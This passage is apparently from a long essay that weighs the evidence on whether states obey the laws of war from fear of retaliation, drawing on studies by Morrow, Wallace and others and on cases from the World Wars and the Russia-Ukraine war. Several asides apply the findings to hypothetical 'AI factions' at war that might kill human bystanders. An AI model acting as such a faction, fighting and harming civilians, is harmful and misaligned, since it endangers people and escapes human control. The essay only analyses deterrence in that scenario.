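The claim that states obey mainly because they fear retaliation depends most on how strongly they respond to an enemy's conduct. Even when both sides have ratified the treaty, a side's own conduct is about one level worse on the four-level scale if its enemy ignores a rule than if its enemy obeys it completely. Few influences that Morrow measured are as large, but the shift would be three levels if only the enemy's conduct mattered. Morrow writes that "Reciprocity on the laws of war is not a tit-for-tat process."

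### Speed, strength and responsibility

Scores for a whole war don't record the order of events, so Morrow and Jo also looked for the date on which each side first broke each rule. The daily risk of a first violation is highest when the war begins and falls by more than half within a month. About 15% of sides have broken a given rule after one month, and more than 40% after a year. Once one side has broken a rule, the other usually breaks it soon after. Morrow estimates the chance at almost five in six within five days and 95% within a month.

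These figures suggest swift retaliation, but some of the speed may arise because both armies begin taking prisoners in the same early battles. If each army shot prisoners after its first victory, a few days apart, it would look as though one had retaliated against the other. When Morrow and Jo could not find the exact date of a first violation, they also used the date of the nearest battle or event. Morrow excludes violations on the same day, which removes only the most obvious coincidences. He also cautions that the dates do not show how large the second violation was or whether the army meant it as retaliation.

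Morrow's models implied that threats of retaliation restrain a much stronger side less, and the evidence for this is mixed. Enemies' compliance records differ more when one side is much stronger, as expected if the weaker side could not retaliate. But the effect shrinks by about half and is no longer statistically significant when Morrow leaves out the assumed ratings. He also tested directly whether a side's response to violations depends on its relative strength and found no effect. Stronger sides commit more violations than weaker ones, except where both have ratified the treaty. Wars between unequal enemies nevertheless contain fewer violations in total, perhaps because the stronger army prevents the weaker one from committing many.

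Governments also have to decide whether an enemy's soldiers were acting on orders. Morrow and Jo report that states are more likely to respond in kind to crimes by individual soldiers than to crimes of policy. This makes some sense, since retaliation may persuade a government to discipline its troops. But in the main analysis of the 2009 draft, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Violations that were government policy are clearly worse on average. Almost three fifths of these cases fell to low compliance or noncompliance, whereas the side still reached high compliance about two thirds of the time when individuals were responsible.

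### Which rules armies keep

States comply best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by those on ceasefires, war at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. The gap between the first and last of these is about one level of compliance, as large as the effect of facing a lawless enemy when both sides have ratified the treaty. The difference between prisoners and civilians is small enough to be due to chance.

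Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, and a captain decides whether his ship rescues the survivors of one it has sunk, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or rob a farmer. The more people can break a rule on their own initiative, the more noise both sides must deal with. Civilians are also less protected because they usually cannot retaliate against the army harming them. The ranking fits this explanation, although the assumption that every state could have made gas probably overstates compliance at the top of the list.

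Ratification by both sides seems to improve compliance with the rules that commanders control. Across bombing, gas, ceasefires and war at sea, both sides complied fully in 59 of 104 comparisons (57%) where both had ratified, against 44 of 119 (37%) where neither had. However, no treaty on aerial bombing had ever entered into force, so every bombing case falls in the group without ratification, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the treaties from whatever makes bombing different. The states that ratified may also have been more likely to comply anyway, since Morrow's own theory holds that governments that intend to break a rule tend not to ratify it.

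Morrow found few cases in which one side behaved well while the other ignored the rule. In most of them, the better-behaved side had little ability to retaliate, either because it had hardly any aircraft or because its navy never reached the enemy's merchant ships. He counts only seven in which a side seems to have chosen not to respond, all concerning the wounded. The rarity of such restraint is the best statistical evidence that states do not simply follow their consciences. But in the more common situation, where both sides comply, Morrow acknowledges that he cannot tell a government that fears retaliation from one that would have behaved well anyway.

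### Whether violations spread between rules

Morrow also tested whether firewalls keep retaliation within the rule that was broken. For each side and each issue, he took the part of the score that his main analysis failed to predict after accounting for the enemy's conduct on that issue. He then checked whether, for example, an unexpectedly bad record by one side on prisoners went with an unexpectedly bad record by its enemy on civilians. Eight issues make 28 such combinations, and if sides regularly retaliated across rules, many of them should show positive correlations.

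Worse conduct by one side on one issue did not reliably go with worse conduct by the other side on a different issue. Five of the 28 correlations were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about three. Only one, between civilians and cultural property, was significant at the 5% level, and it was weak (0.15, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Two of the five were negative, meaning that worse conduct by one side went with better conduct by the other. Bombing and prisoners, the combination in Japan's Enemy Airmen Act, had a correlation of 0.14, significant only at the 10% level.

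Morrow then repeated the test within each side, with very different results. Armies that behaved unexpectedly badly on one issue tended to do so on others. Of the 28 correlations, 15 were positive and significant, nine of them at the 0.001 level. The links were mostly within two groups of issues. One was bombing, gas and war at sea, where commanders decide, and the other was the treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded, where discipline in the ranks matters more. Some armies are therefore more lawful than others for reasons that neither the enemy's conduct on the issue nor Morrow's other measures capture. Morrow suggests discipline and government policy as explanations. This counts against the claim that fear is the main reason states obey.

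The test can detect only regular patterns, so it does not rule out linkage in particular wars. It also covers only linkage between one law of war and another, not responses such as seizing assets, cutting off trade or arming rebels, which a government might fear more. Still, an enemy could punish an AI faction for killing civilians only through linkage, and Morrow found little sign of regular linkage even among the laws of war.

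### The killing of civilians

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, analysed all the wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer enemy civilians. The result was the same for democracies that had joined, and for wars in which both sides had joined. The researchers also could not explain the killing by whether a state was democratic or by ethnic and religious differences between the enemies.

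One study's explanation is that armies kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. As this predicts, states killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas, and long wars, and when they fought for expansive aims such as conquest.

This is strong evidence against relying on treaties to protect civilians, but weaker evidence that fear of retaliation fails to restrain combatants, because treaty membership is only a rough stand-in for that fear. Two states with large bomber fleets could deter each other without a treaty, and two members of the same treaty might be unable to reach each other's cities. The finding about long wars is harder to reconcile with the theory, because in the simple repeated game retaliation deters best when both sides expect the war to last. But a long war also allows more time for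 killing, so a higher total death toll does not mean that the monthly toll was higher.

### The treatment of prisoners

Wallace (2012) covered 79 wars from 1898 to 2003 and studied only the treatment of prisoners, where retaliation in kind should be easiest. He included a state only if it set its own policy on prisoners and had captured some of the enemy. This rule avoids crediting Belgium, which Germany overran in 1940, with humane treatment of German prisoners when it seems to have taken none. He rated each state's abuse as low, medium or high on six counts (execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced military service, hard labour, and poor food and housing) and took the worst of the six as its overall rating. A state that fed its prisoners well but systematically executed some would rate as a severe abuser. Independent coders agreed about 70% of the time.

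A state was more than twice as likely to abuse prisoners severely if its enemy's abuse was severe rather than medium. In Wallace's main model, the chance of severe abuse is 31% when every factor is at its average. Attrition doubled the chance of severe abuse, and an attempt to annex territory tripled it. Democracies were less than half as likely as other states to abuse prisoners severely. Relative strength made no clear difference. Severe abuse was 44% more likely after 1949 than before, despite the new Geneva Conventions.

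Wallace also included a separate measure of deterrence, which was whether both sides held prisoners. This comes closer to premise 1, because a state whose soldiers are in enemy hands can fear retaliation before anyone has been abused. States in that position did treat prisoners better, and the estimated effect was about as large as that of being a democracy. But the result narrowly missed significance even at the 10% level, so his evidence for deterrence was weaker than his evidence for retaliation.

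There are two reasons not to read too much into the near miss. Both sides take prisoners in most wars, which leaves few cases for comparison. The model also adjusts for the enemy's actual abuse, so if holding each other's soldiers makes both sides behave better, the adjustment will hide the part of that benefit that appears as less abuse by the enemy. The doubling may be an overestimate, because Wallace's main model uses the enemy's recorded conduct directly, and part of the effect may be the state's influence on its enemy.

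Democracies seemed more sensitive to this danger. Their chance of committing severe abuse was 19 percentage points lower when both sides held prisoners, and 18 points lower even when the enemy was abusing their captured soldiers. The second figure suggests that democracies often decline to retaliate, whether from principle or to avoid making matters worse. But adding these combinations of factors did not significantly improve Wallace's model, so the figures are tentative.

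### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about treaties. Morrow finds that joint ratification strengthens both restraint and retaliation, Wallace finds a modest improvement when both sides have ratified (significant only at the 10% level), and Valentino, Huth and Croco find no effect. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things.

Morrow's rules count looting, artillery fire on towns and the United States' wartime internment of Japanese residents as treatment of civilians, but put killing by aerial bombing under a separate issue. When Syria attacked Israeli civilians in 1967, for example, he and Jo counted the shelling under civilians and the air raids under bombing. The dataset treats bombing as never having had a treaty in force, so a state that bombed enemy cities is not recorded as breaking a treaty it had ratified. If Valentino, Huth and Croco count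 the same deaths as intentional killing by a member of the Hague Conventions, the raids become evidence that treaties fail. The same campaign can therefore leave Morrow's estimate of the effect of joint ratification unchanged and pull theirs towards zero.

The studies also measured different quantities. Morrow's score stops at 16, so an army that murders ten thousand civilians and one that murders a million may receive the same rating. A count of deaths has no upper limit, and a few enormous massacres can dominate it. Both results could be correct, because a treaty might discourage looting and casual murder without stopping a government that has decided on mass killing.

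The studies disagree less than their main findings suggest, because Morrow's claim is mainly about how strongly enemies respond to each other. Before making his adjustments, he found little difference between states that had ratified and states that had not, and even afterwards he describes the deterrent effect of joint ratification as not strong. Ratification on its own made no difference to governments that were not democratic. Democracies that had ratified behaved better than most states, while democracies that had not ratified behaved worst of all, and bombing accounts for only about a third of that poor record. Wallace suspects that the effect of democracy varies with the rule and warns against lumping different rules together. His warning also applies to Morrow's main result, because Morrow allows each issue its own average level of compliance but estimates a single strength of response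 across all eight. The doubling he found is therefore an average, and the effect could be much larger for prisoners than for civilians.

In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the 2014 book, Adam Chilton raises further objections. He finds it hard to follow how Morrow tests each idea, because the theory chapter ends with seven hypotheses, the plain-language statistical chapter begins with six questions, and the technical version has five. He also doubts that the results will carry over to future wars. Almost every state has now ratified the 1949 Conventions, so ratification no longer distinguishes states that mean to comply from those that do not. Morrow also studied only wars between states, and wars within states have become more common.

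Morrow's data end in 1991 and the other two datasets end in 2003, so none includes the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Wallace's work comes closest to an independent check on Morrow, and it supports him on the treatment of prisoners, finding that states whose soldiers suffer abuse are more likely to abuse prisoners themselves. Chilton argues in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* that the limits of historical data had stalled research, so he used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. He found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. His evidence is about voters, though, and a government at war may ignore them.

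### How far the numbers support premise 1

Premise 1 was that states obey the laws of war mainly because they fear retaliation. The premise concerns why states obey when they do, so low compliance does not refute it. It would be false if most of the states that obeyed did so for other reasons, and it might hold for some rules but not others.

Chemical weapons offer the most favourable conditions for reciprocity. Commanders control them, violations are hard to blame on a stray soldier, and compliance is high. Fear of retaliation may well be the main reason for that compliance, but Morrow's figures cannot confirm it, because they do not separate states that feared gas in return from states that had no gas or no use for it.

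The evidence that fear matters is stronger for prisoners, because in two separately built datasets mistreatment by one side goes with mistreatment by the other. But in Wallace's estimates, an attempt to annex territory raises the risk of severe abuse at least as much as abuse by the enemy does, and the nature of the government matters about as much as the exchange of captives. Fear of retaliation can reasonably be called one of the main reasons states treat prisoners decently, but the statistics do not show that it is the main one.

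Support for reciprocity is weakest for distinction, the rule against attacking civilians. Morrow ranks compliance lowest on the treatment of civilians, and Valentino, Huth and Croco found that joining the treaties made no difference to how many civilians states deliberately killed. Their results fit the idea that governments consider what they would gain from killing civilians. Governments might also consider the harm they would suffer from retaliation, but nobody has measured that harm across many wars. Aerial bombing is the obvious place to look, since bombers let a state retaliate against distant cities, but the statistical evidence is limited because in many wars only one side could bomb.

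Hardly anyone has studied proportionality statistically. Morrow says he did not try to make precise legal judgments of disputed acts, and he names proportionality as one of the questions that make them disputed. Valentino, Huth and Croco counted intentional killings, which exclude incidental deaths. To test compliance with the rule, a researcher would need to know how many civilian deaths commanders expected from each attack and how valuable they thought the target was, and armies seldom publish either. There is therefore almost no statistical evidence for or against Premise 1 on proportionality, the rule that would matter most to human bystanders if AI factions killed them through indifference.

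## What happened when retaliation was possible and when it was not

Particular wars can sometimes show whether fear of retaliation restrains governments, because an enemy may gain or lose the power to retaliate within months while the governments and treaties stay the same. If fear does restrain them, they should behave better once the enemy has hostages or bombers, and worse once it has lost them. Other things tend to change at the same time, so this evidence is imperfect, but it comes closer than the statistics to showing cause and effect.

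### The shackling crisis

In 1942 Britain and Germany each held thousands of the other's soldiers, and both had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, which banned reprisals against them. On 19 August a largely Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe. The Germans captured about 2,000 of the raiders, along with an order telling them to tie prisoners' hands to stop the prisoners from destroying documents.

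Malpass's (2016) doctoral thesis on British attitudes to German prisoners describes what happened next. On 2 September Germany threatened to shackle the men from Dieppe, but held off when Britain replied that no such order existed and that Britain would rescind any that did. A month later British commandos landed on Sark, a Channel island under German occupation. They tied the hands of some German engineers and shot four who tried to escape.

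When Germany renewed its threat, the British cabinet met on 8 October. The War Office argued that the convention did not explicitly forbid tying a captive's hands, and that tying him was more humane than shooting him. Ministers condemned the German threat as a breach of the convention's ban on reprisals against prisoners. They also announced that if Germany went ahead, Britain would chain an equal number of German prisoners, which would also be a reprisal.

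The next day the German High Command announced that it had manacled 107 officers and 1,269 other ranks, and that it would shackle three times as many if Britain retaliated. At noon on 10 October the British handcuffed the same numbers of German officers and men, according to an *Evening Standard* report reprinted in New Zealand (*Nazi Prisoners Shackled*, Papers Past). Germany then shackled more prisoners, including some who had never been at Dieppe and some who were not soldiers in the army, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*.

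Retaliation did not make Germany stop, and Britain gave way first. Newspaper readers wrote in to object, and one asked whether the country wanted a "neck and neck" race with the Germans in cruelty. Britain also needed Canada's cooperation, because Canada held more German prisoners than Britain did and most of the men taken at Dieppe were Canadian. At a camp in Bowmanville, Ontario, German prisoners refused the shackles, barricaded themselves in and took up hockey sticks and bricks, according to Legion Magazine. The Canadian government eventually persuaded the British to stop, according to the summary of Vance (1995), *Men in Manacles*. Britain freed its prisoners' hands in December 1942. Germany kept up the practice until November 1943, though by the end many guards left the right number of manacles in each room instead of putting them on prisoners.

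After reading a report on reprisals in the First World War, Churchill concluded that Britain should avoid them, because Hitler's government would go further than the British public's conscience would allow Britain to go. In March 1915 the Admiralty had put captured submarine crews in separate detention as suspected war criminals. Germany responded by moving British prisoners from prominent families into ordinary and military prisons, and Parliament forced the Admiralty to back down. In both quarrels the side with more scruples, or with a public that could make itself heard, lost. The simple repeated-game model leaves out this difference, because in it both sides can threaten the same retaliation and are equally willing to carry it out.

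Fear of worse retaliation may still have limited the dispute. Malpass considers the chaining more a symbolic act than an attempt to harm the men, and neither government starved or shot the prisoners it had shackled. But on 18 October 1942 Hitler secretly ordered his troops to kill captured commandos, even those who surrendered, and complained in the order that the British tied up their prisoners. In March 1944 the Gestapo shot 50 airmen recaptured after a mass escape from the camp at Sagan. By then the Western Allies held far more German prisoners than in 1942, having taken over 100,000 in Tunisia alone, but their power to retaliate did not protect those 50 men.

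### German camps in the west and the east

Morrow, quoted by Chilton, estimates that about 100,000 Western prisoners died in German camps, or 4% of those held, compared with more than three million Soviet prisoners, or 57%. The same government ran both sets of camps at the same time, so Germany's constitution, wealth or army alone cannot explain the difference.

Morrow attributes the difference to ratification. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the 1929 convention and expected each other to keep it, while the Soviet Union had not ratified it and gave little sign that it would comply. German leaders used the same argument. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command, testified at Nuremberg that Hitler often cited the Soviet failure to ratify, but he added in the same answer that ideology had played a part (TracesOfWar, *Morning session April 5, part 1*).

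The record from 1941 makes the legal argument look like a pretext. On 15 September Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, protested against new rules for handling Soviet prisoners. He accepted that the convention did not bind Germany towards the Soviet Union, but said that Germany was still bound by older general law, which treated captivity only as a way to keep soldiers out of the fighting. Keitel wrote on the memorandum that such objections came from a chivalrous idea of war, and added, "This is the destruction of an ideology". The Nuremberg judges held that Canaris had stated the law correctly, and that the defence that the Soviet Union had not ratified the convention was "quite without foundation" (judgment excerpted on the French history site PHDN).

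Germany also had chances to bargain. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the older Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, and Germany refused. That autumn the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, suggested other routes in a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt)*. The Soviet Union could join the convention at once. If not, it could declare that it would apply the main articles on terms of reciprocity, or sign a separate agreement with Germany that copied those articles without mentioning Geneva.

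The Soviet side was not eager to join the convention either. Steinhardt had reported, in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State*, that Soviet officials thought it unnecessary because they claimed to treat German prisoners far better than Germany treated Soviet ones already. They also resented Switzerland, the convention's custodian, for never having recognised their government. Both sides were therefore partly responsible for the failure to agree. But Germany had made its most murderous decisions before either side had taken a prisoner, so Soviet treatment of captured Germans could not have provoked them. In March 1941, three months before the invasion, Hitler told his generals that a communist was no comrade-in-arms before or after battle.

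Hull also worried that the breakdown in the east would spread, and asked his diplomats to warn London that Germany might start treating British prisoners worse. Germany did not mistreat them on anything like the scale seen in the east. It largely kept its treatment of each enemy separate. Similarly, Morrow found that armies do not regularly respond to a violation of one rule by breaking a different one.

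Germany began to change its policy towards Soviet prisoners in the spring of 1942, when over two million of them were already dead and it realised that it would need the survivors' labour. Jacques, in *A ‘Most Astonishing’ Circumstance*, describes this change and emphasises how little it improved the prisoners' lives, especially in the mines. Because the change began before the Soviet army first captured large numbers of Germans, at Stalingrad in early 1943, the need for labour seems to have saved more Soviet prisoners than the threat of retaliation did.

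### Jewish prisoners from Western armies

Jacques mainly studies the more than 60,000 Jewish soldiers from the American, British and French armies who became prisoners of Germany. Guards often segregated and humiliated them, and some suffered much worse. In one case the Germans sent 80 American Jews to a hard-labour camp at Berga. Yet in general Jewish prisoners received about the same treatment as their comrades, and most survived, even though German ideology marked them for death and Germany was murdering Jewish civilians across Europe, including some of these soldiers' own families.

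Most historians who discuss the puzzle point to fear of reprisals against German prisoners. Jacques thinks this cannot be the whole answer, because Hitler was willing to endanger captured Germans in the east. Also, about 55,000 of these Jewish prisoners were French, and France had to hand back its German prisoners under the armistice of June 1940. For most of the war, the French government therefore had no German prisoners against whom it could retaliate. Germany may have had something else to lose, since it wanted France to go on collaborating, but that is linkage at most.

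Jacques's alternative explanation is that German officers saw Western soldiers as fellow professionals from nations that would still exist after the war. One camp commander reminded his staff that every war ends and that "after a war the nations have to live together again". In the east, Germany intended to destroy or absorb the populations it was fighting. Jacques's explanation is partly about identity, but it resembles the weight the model gives to the future. A government that plans to deal with an enemy for decades has reasons to keep its prisoners alive that a government planning to eliminate the enemy lacks. The explanation also fits a lasting relationship better than a single round of hostage-taking.

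### When one side had no hostages

Germany invaded Poland in September 1939 and won in about five weeks. Both countries had ratified the 1929 convention, so ratification alone should have protected Polish prisoners. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *German atrocities committed against prisoners of war during World War II*, puts the number of Polish prisoners murdered during the invasion at about 3,000. Poland captured few Germans, and they were soon free. The killings fit the theory that captors behave worse when they don't fear retaliation, but German contempt for Poles could also explain them. Many Polish officers survived the war in German camps even though Poland no longer held any German prisoners, so the absence of hostages did not by itself determine how Germany treated its prisoners.

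The other natural experiment came in 1945, when the Allies overran the camps and recovered their own men, so Germany could no longer retaliate if the Allies mistreated German captives. American commanders had already decided to classify many surrendering Germans as "disarmed enemy forces" and not as prisoners of war, which let them provide less food and shelter than the convention required. They held hundreds of thousands of men in open fields along the Rhine that spring and summer. Estimates of the deaths there mostly run from 3,000 to 10,000. The United States also transferred several hundred thousand prisoners to France for forced labour, and some had to clear mines.

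The timing is what the theory predicts, and historians such as Simon MacKenzie have read it that way. But it is hard to separate the loss of fear of retaliation from the effects of hunger and anger, because millions of Germans surrendered within weeks, when food was short across Europe, and Allied soldiers had just seen the concentration camps. The treatment of German prisoners also never became nearly as bad as Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners, so something else was still restraining the Allies.

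### Gas

Chemical weapons provide a clearer comparison, because some governments faced one enemy that could retaliate with gas and another that could not. In 1935 and 1936 Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia, which had none, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banning the use of chemical weapons. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which could do little to retaliate. In June 1942 President Roosevelt publicly threatened retaliation, and Japan did not use gas against American forces. This supports the claim that fear of retaliation restrains combatants more directly than Morrow's figures on gas do.

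Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War and did not use them against each other in battle. German chemists had developed nerve agents, which the Allies did not have, but German experts suspected that the Allies had them too. In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet army, Britain would use it against German cities. The Allies also kept gas near the front so that they could retaliate. In December 1943 German aircraft sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs for this purpose at the Italian port of Bari, and the leaking chemicals killed dozens of Allied servicemen.

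Fear of retaliation also restrained the British. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military advisers to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany would respond in kind. By early 1945 Germany had almost no chance of winning, so the prospect of future battles gave it little reason to hold back, but Allied bombers could still reach any German city. The model's threshold depends on the harm in the next round, which can be great even for a side that is losing the war.

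Retaliation did not stop the use of gas in the First World War. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Britain retaliated with gas at Loos in September, and both sides kept using it until the armistice. The Second World War differed because nobody had started using gas. Armies also had practical reasons to avoid it, since it slowed an advance and forced their own men into masks, so fear of retaliation was probably not the only cause of restraint.

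The same German state used gas to murder Jews and other civilians in extermination camps. It acted out of hatred, but the victims also had no army that would retaliate with gas on their behalf, and the Allied threats covered only gas on the battlefield. Human bystanders in a war between AI factions could similarly have no one to retaliate for them, whatever the factions' motives.

### Truces in the trenches

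The clearest example of reciprocity among soldiers comes from the quieter parts of the Western Front. From late 1914, British, French and German battalions faced each other across the same stretch of ground for weeks at a time, and many settled into what the British called "live and let live". Gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour each day so that everyone could keep away. Neither side fired on the other's ration parties, since the other could then do the same. Some units had snipers hit one spot on a wall repeatedly to show what they could do. If one side killed somebody, the other might fire two or three shells for each one it had received, and then stop.

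The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these truces to show that cooperation can arise between enemies without friendship or a treaty. It was possible because the same men expected to face each other again the next day, each side could see what the other was doing, and each could hurt the other at any time. In Morrow's battlefield model, by contrast, a soldier never meets the same opponent twice.

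The generals disliked the truces and ended them by ordering raids. They could not tell whether gunners were missing on purpose, but raids were hard to fake because the raiders had to bring back prisoners or enemy dead. The other side responded to each raid with one of its own. The truces also protected only the soldiers who made them. The laws of war allowed those soldiers to shoot at each other, so they were not obeying a rule when they held fire. Two AI factions might develop similar truces to protect their own machines and still have no reason to spare civilians in a nearby town.

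### City bombing

Britain and Germany could each retaliate by bombing the other's civilians, and for a while both held back. When the war began in September 1939, Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. During the first winter, British bombers mostly dropped leaflets over Germany. The Luftwaffe did bomb Warsaw heavily, but Poland had no bomber force that could do the same to Berlin. If fear of retaliation restrained Germany, we would expect it to bomb Warsaw and spare London, as it did in those first months.

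The restraint broke down in stages. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed more than 800 people, and the next day the British cabinet allowed attacks on industry in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August some German crews bombed central London, apparently by mistake, and Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night. Hitler promised in a speech on 4 September to erase British cities, and the mass raids on London began three days later. After the Germans wrecked much of Coventry in November, the British deliberately targeted the centre of Mannheim. After the British burned the old town of Lübeck in March 1942, Germany bombed Exeter, Bath and other historic English towns. Germany later called its flying bombs and rockets *Vergeltungswaffen*, or retaliation weapons.

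An accident led to retaliation, and the other side mistook the retaliation for a new attack, as Morrow's idea of noise predicts. But noise does not explain why the bombing kept growing for four more years. After the fall of France, Britain had no other way to strike Germany, and its air staff believed that bombing would break German industry and morale. In the model's terms, the expected military gain now exceeded the expected harm from the enemy's reply. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians over the whole war. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand Germans, many of them after the Luftwaffe had lost most of its power to retaliate. Those later deaths support the theory, but only as evidence of what happened once the fear of retaliation was gone.

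The public does not seem to have driven this escalation, at least in Britain. Malpass cites surveys by Mass-Observation, a British social research organisation, which regularly found that people who had just lived through a raid seldom talked of revenge on German civilians. Yet people's views on which reprisals were acceptable could be odd. A retired naval commander wrote to his local paper that chaining prisoners was wrong because the convention forbade it. He proposed wiping out a small German city instead, which he did not think any treaty banned.

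### Russia and Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, each side has held soldiers captured from the other. Both countries are parties to the 1949 Conventions, and they have exchanged many thousands of prisoners. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and captured hundreds of soldiers, including young conscripts whom the Russian government had promised to keep out of the war. Within three weeks the two sides swapped 115 prisoners each, and the Russians returned had all been captured in Kursk. They exchanged 1,000 people each over three days in May 2025 and, after a gap of several months, another 157 each in February 2026. Having captives to trade clearly helps a government get its own soldiers back.

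Reciprocity has done less to improve how captors treat prisoners. United Nations human rights monitors reported in 2024 that nearly all the released Ukrainian prisoners they had interviewed described torture or other ill-treatment, often throughout their captivity. About half the Russian prisoners they interviewed in Ukraine also described abuse, mostly in the first hours and days after capture, before they reached official camps. In early 2025 the monitors reported a sharp rise in killings of Ukrainian soldiers who had surrendered, with 79 killed since the previous August. Ukraine held Russian prisoners throughout this period, so it could have retaliated. Perhaps the Russian government cared less about what happened to its captured soldiers, or perhaps it expected that Ukraine, which depends on Western support, would not copy the abuse. Either way, this looks more like the Shackling Crisis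 than a stable bargain.

Strikes on energy supplies in the war between Russia and Ukraine provide a test of what happens when one side gains the power to retaliate. In October 2022 Russia began a campaign against Ukraine's power stations and grid, when Ukraine could do little to Russian energy in return. By 2024 Ukraine had long-range drones that were hitting Russian oil refineries. That summer, according to press reports that Moscow denied, the two governments were preparing to meet in Qatar to discuss a mutual halt to such attacks, but Ukraine's advance into Kursk disrupted the plan. In March 2025 they accepted a 30-day pause on energy strikes at American urging, and almost at once each accused the other of breaking it. During severe cold in January 2026 Russia agreed to another short pause, again at American request, but resumed heavy bombing of the energy system within days. Ukraine's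 new weapons may have made Russia willing to discuss limits, but up to then they had not made either side observe any.

### The law of reprisals

Most of these governments described their own worst acts as responses to the enemy's. The law has long had a category for such claims, the reprisal. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, the enemy must have committed a serious violation first, and the reprisal must aim only at making it stop, not at revenge. Other measures must have failed, and the government must, as a rule, have given a warning. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation, the highest level of government must authorise it, and it must end as soon as the enemy obeys the law again.

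An arbitration between Portugal and Germany helped to establish these limits. In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers killed three Germans at Naulila, a post in colonial Angola, after a misunderstanding. Germany sent a force to attack the post and destroy property there. The arbitrators rejected Germany's claim that the raid was a lawful reprisal, because the Portuguese had not broken international law, Germany had not first asked for redress, and the raid was out of all proportion to the deaths.

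States then removed one target after another from the list of lawful reprisals.

| Treaty | Reprisals it forbids |
|---|---|
| 1929 convention on prisoners | Those against prisoners of war |
| 1949 Geneva Conventions | Those against the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, medical staff, prisoners, and civilians in the hands of the enemy |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and on cultural sites, food and water supplies, the environment, dams and nuclear power stations |

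The 1949 Conventions protected the people of an occupied town from reprisals, but not the people of an enemy city from reprisal bombing. The 1977 protocol filled that large gap for the states that ratified it. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it attached a reservation saying that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on British civilians or civilian objects, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures the protocol would otherwise prohibit. It would take them only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning had failed and after a decision at the highest level of government. The United States has never ratified the protocol and does not accept that all of its bans on reprisals bind every state.

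It is disputed whether customary law binds such states anyway. The ICRC's study found that custom forbids reprisals against people protected by the 1949 Conventions, but judged it difficult to conclude that a customary rule yet forbade reprisals against civilians during the fighting. In 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal went further in the *Kupreškić* case, holding that such reprisals were unlawful for everyone. It relied heavily on moral principle and less on what states had done. In a later case, *Martić*, the tribunal's judges tested the shelling of Zagreb against the traditional conditions for a reprisal and found that it failed them, which suggests that the ban was not yet beyond doubt.

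### Did the bans remove the law's main sanction?

The case against banning reprisals begins with the fact that the law's other sanctions, such as trials, are weak. If the victim may not break the rule in return either, a government that bombs cities gets the military benefit and keeps its own cities safe, at least from an enemy that obeys the law. On this view, the threat of reprisal was the only sanction that could affect a government during the fighting, and the treaties took it away only from those who obey the law. The history of gas is the best support for this argument. The Allies deterred Germany by threatening terrible harm to German civilians, and under the 1977 protocol a party without a reservation like Britain's could not lawfully carry out that threat.

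The objection to reprisals is that they fall on people who did nothing. One letter writer whom Malpass quotes from October 1942 said that reprisal, like war, "punishes the wrong people" while those responsible escape for the time being. In March 1944, after Italian partisans killed 33 men of a German police unit in Rome, the Germans shot 335 prisoners and other captives in the Ardeatine Caves and called it a reprisal. Occupying armies used reprisals against people who had no power to retaliate, which is a large part of why states banned such reprisals in 1949.

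Reprisals also tend to escalate, because each government judges its own case. Germany saw the shackling as a response to Dieppe and Sark, while Britain saw it as a new violation that deserved its own response. The ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners*, quoting the historian Alfred de Zayas, credits the organisation's constant efforts, not either side's threats, with breaking what he calls a vicious circle. The law does not generally allow a reprisal against a lawful reprisal, but this rule does little to prevent escalation when each side believes the other's reprisal was unlawful.

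The bans may also have removed less than their critics suppose. Peeler (2016), in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that states took the most obvious forms of reciprocity out of the treaties after 1945 but kept others. One is what he calls strategic reciprocity, which a government can practise as a policy whatever its legal duties. During the Vietnam War, the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status, and Peeler treats extending such protections beyond what the law requires as a way to invite the same in return. A government can withdraw such favours without breaking any rule. Prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine work similarly, since neither side has to agree to the next one.

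On balance, the wartime cases support banning retaliation against prisoners, because it achieved little and the captives suffered for it. The evidence on gas is less clear. The threat of retaliation restrained the bombing of cities for eight months, but once retaliation began, the cycle killed far more people than the first violations had.

Lifting the bans on reprisals would do little to restrain an AI faction. A reprisal is an act that the law would otherwise forbid, and the law already allows an enemy to destroy an AI faction's fighting machines, command centres and weapons factories. The forbidden targets left on the faction's territory would mostly be the homes, water supplies and hospitals of human bystanders.

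## Reasons for restraint other than fear of retaliation

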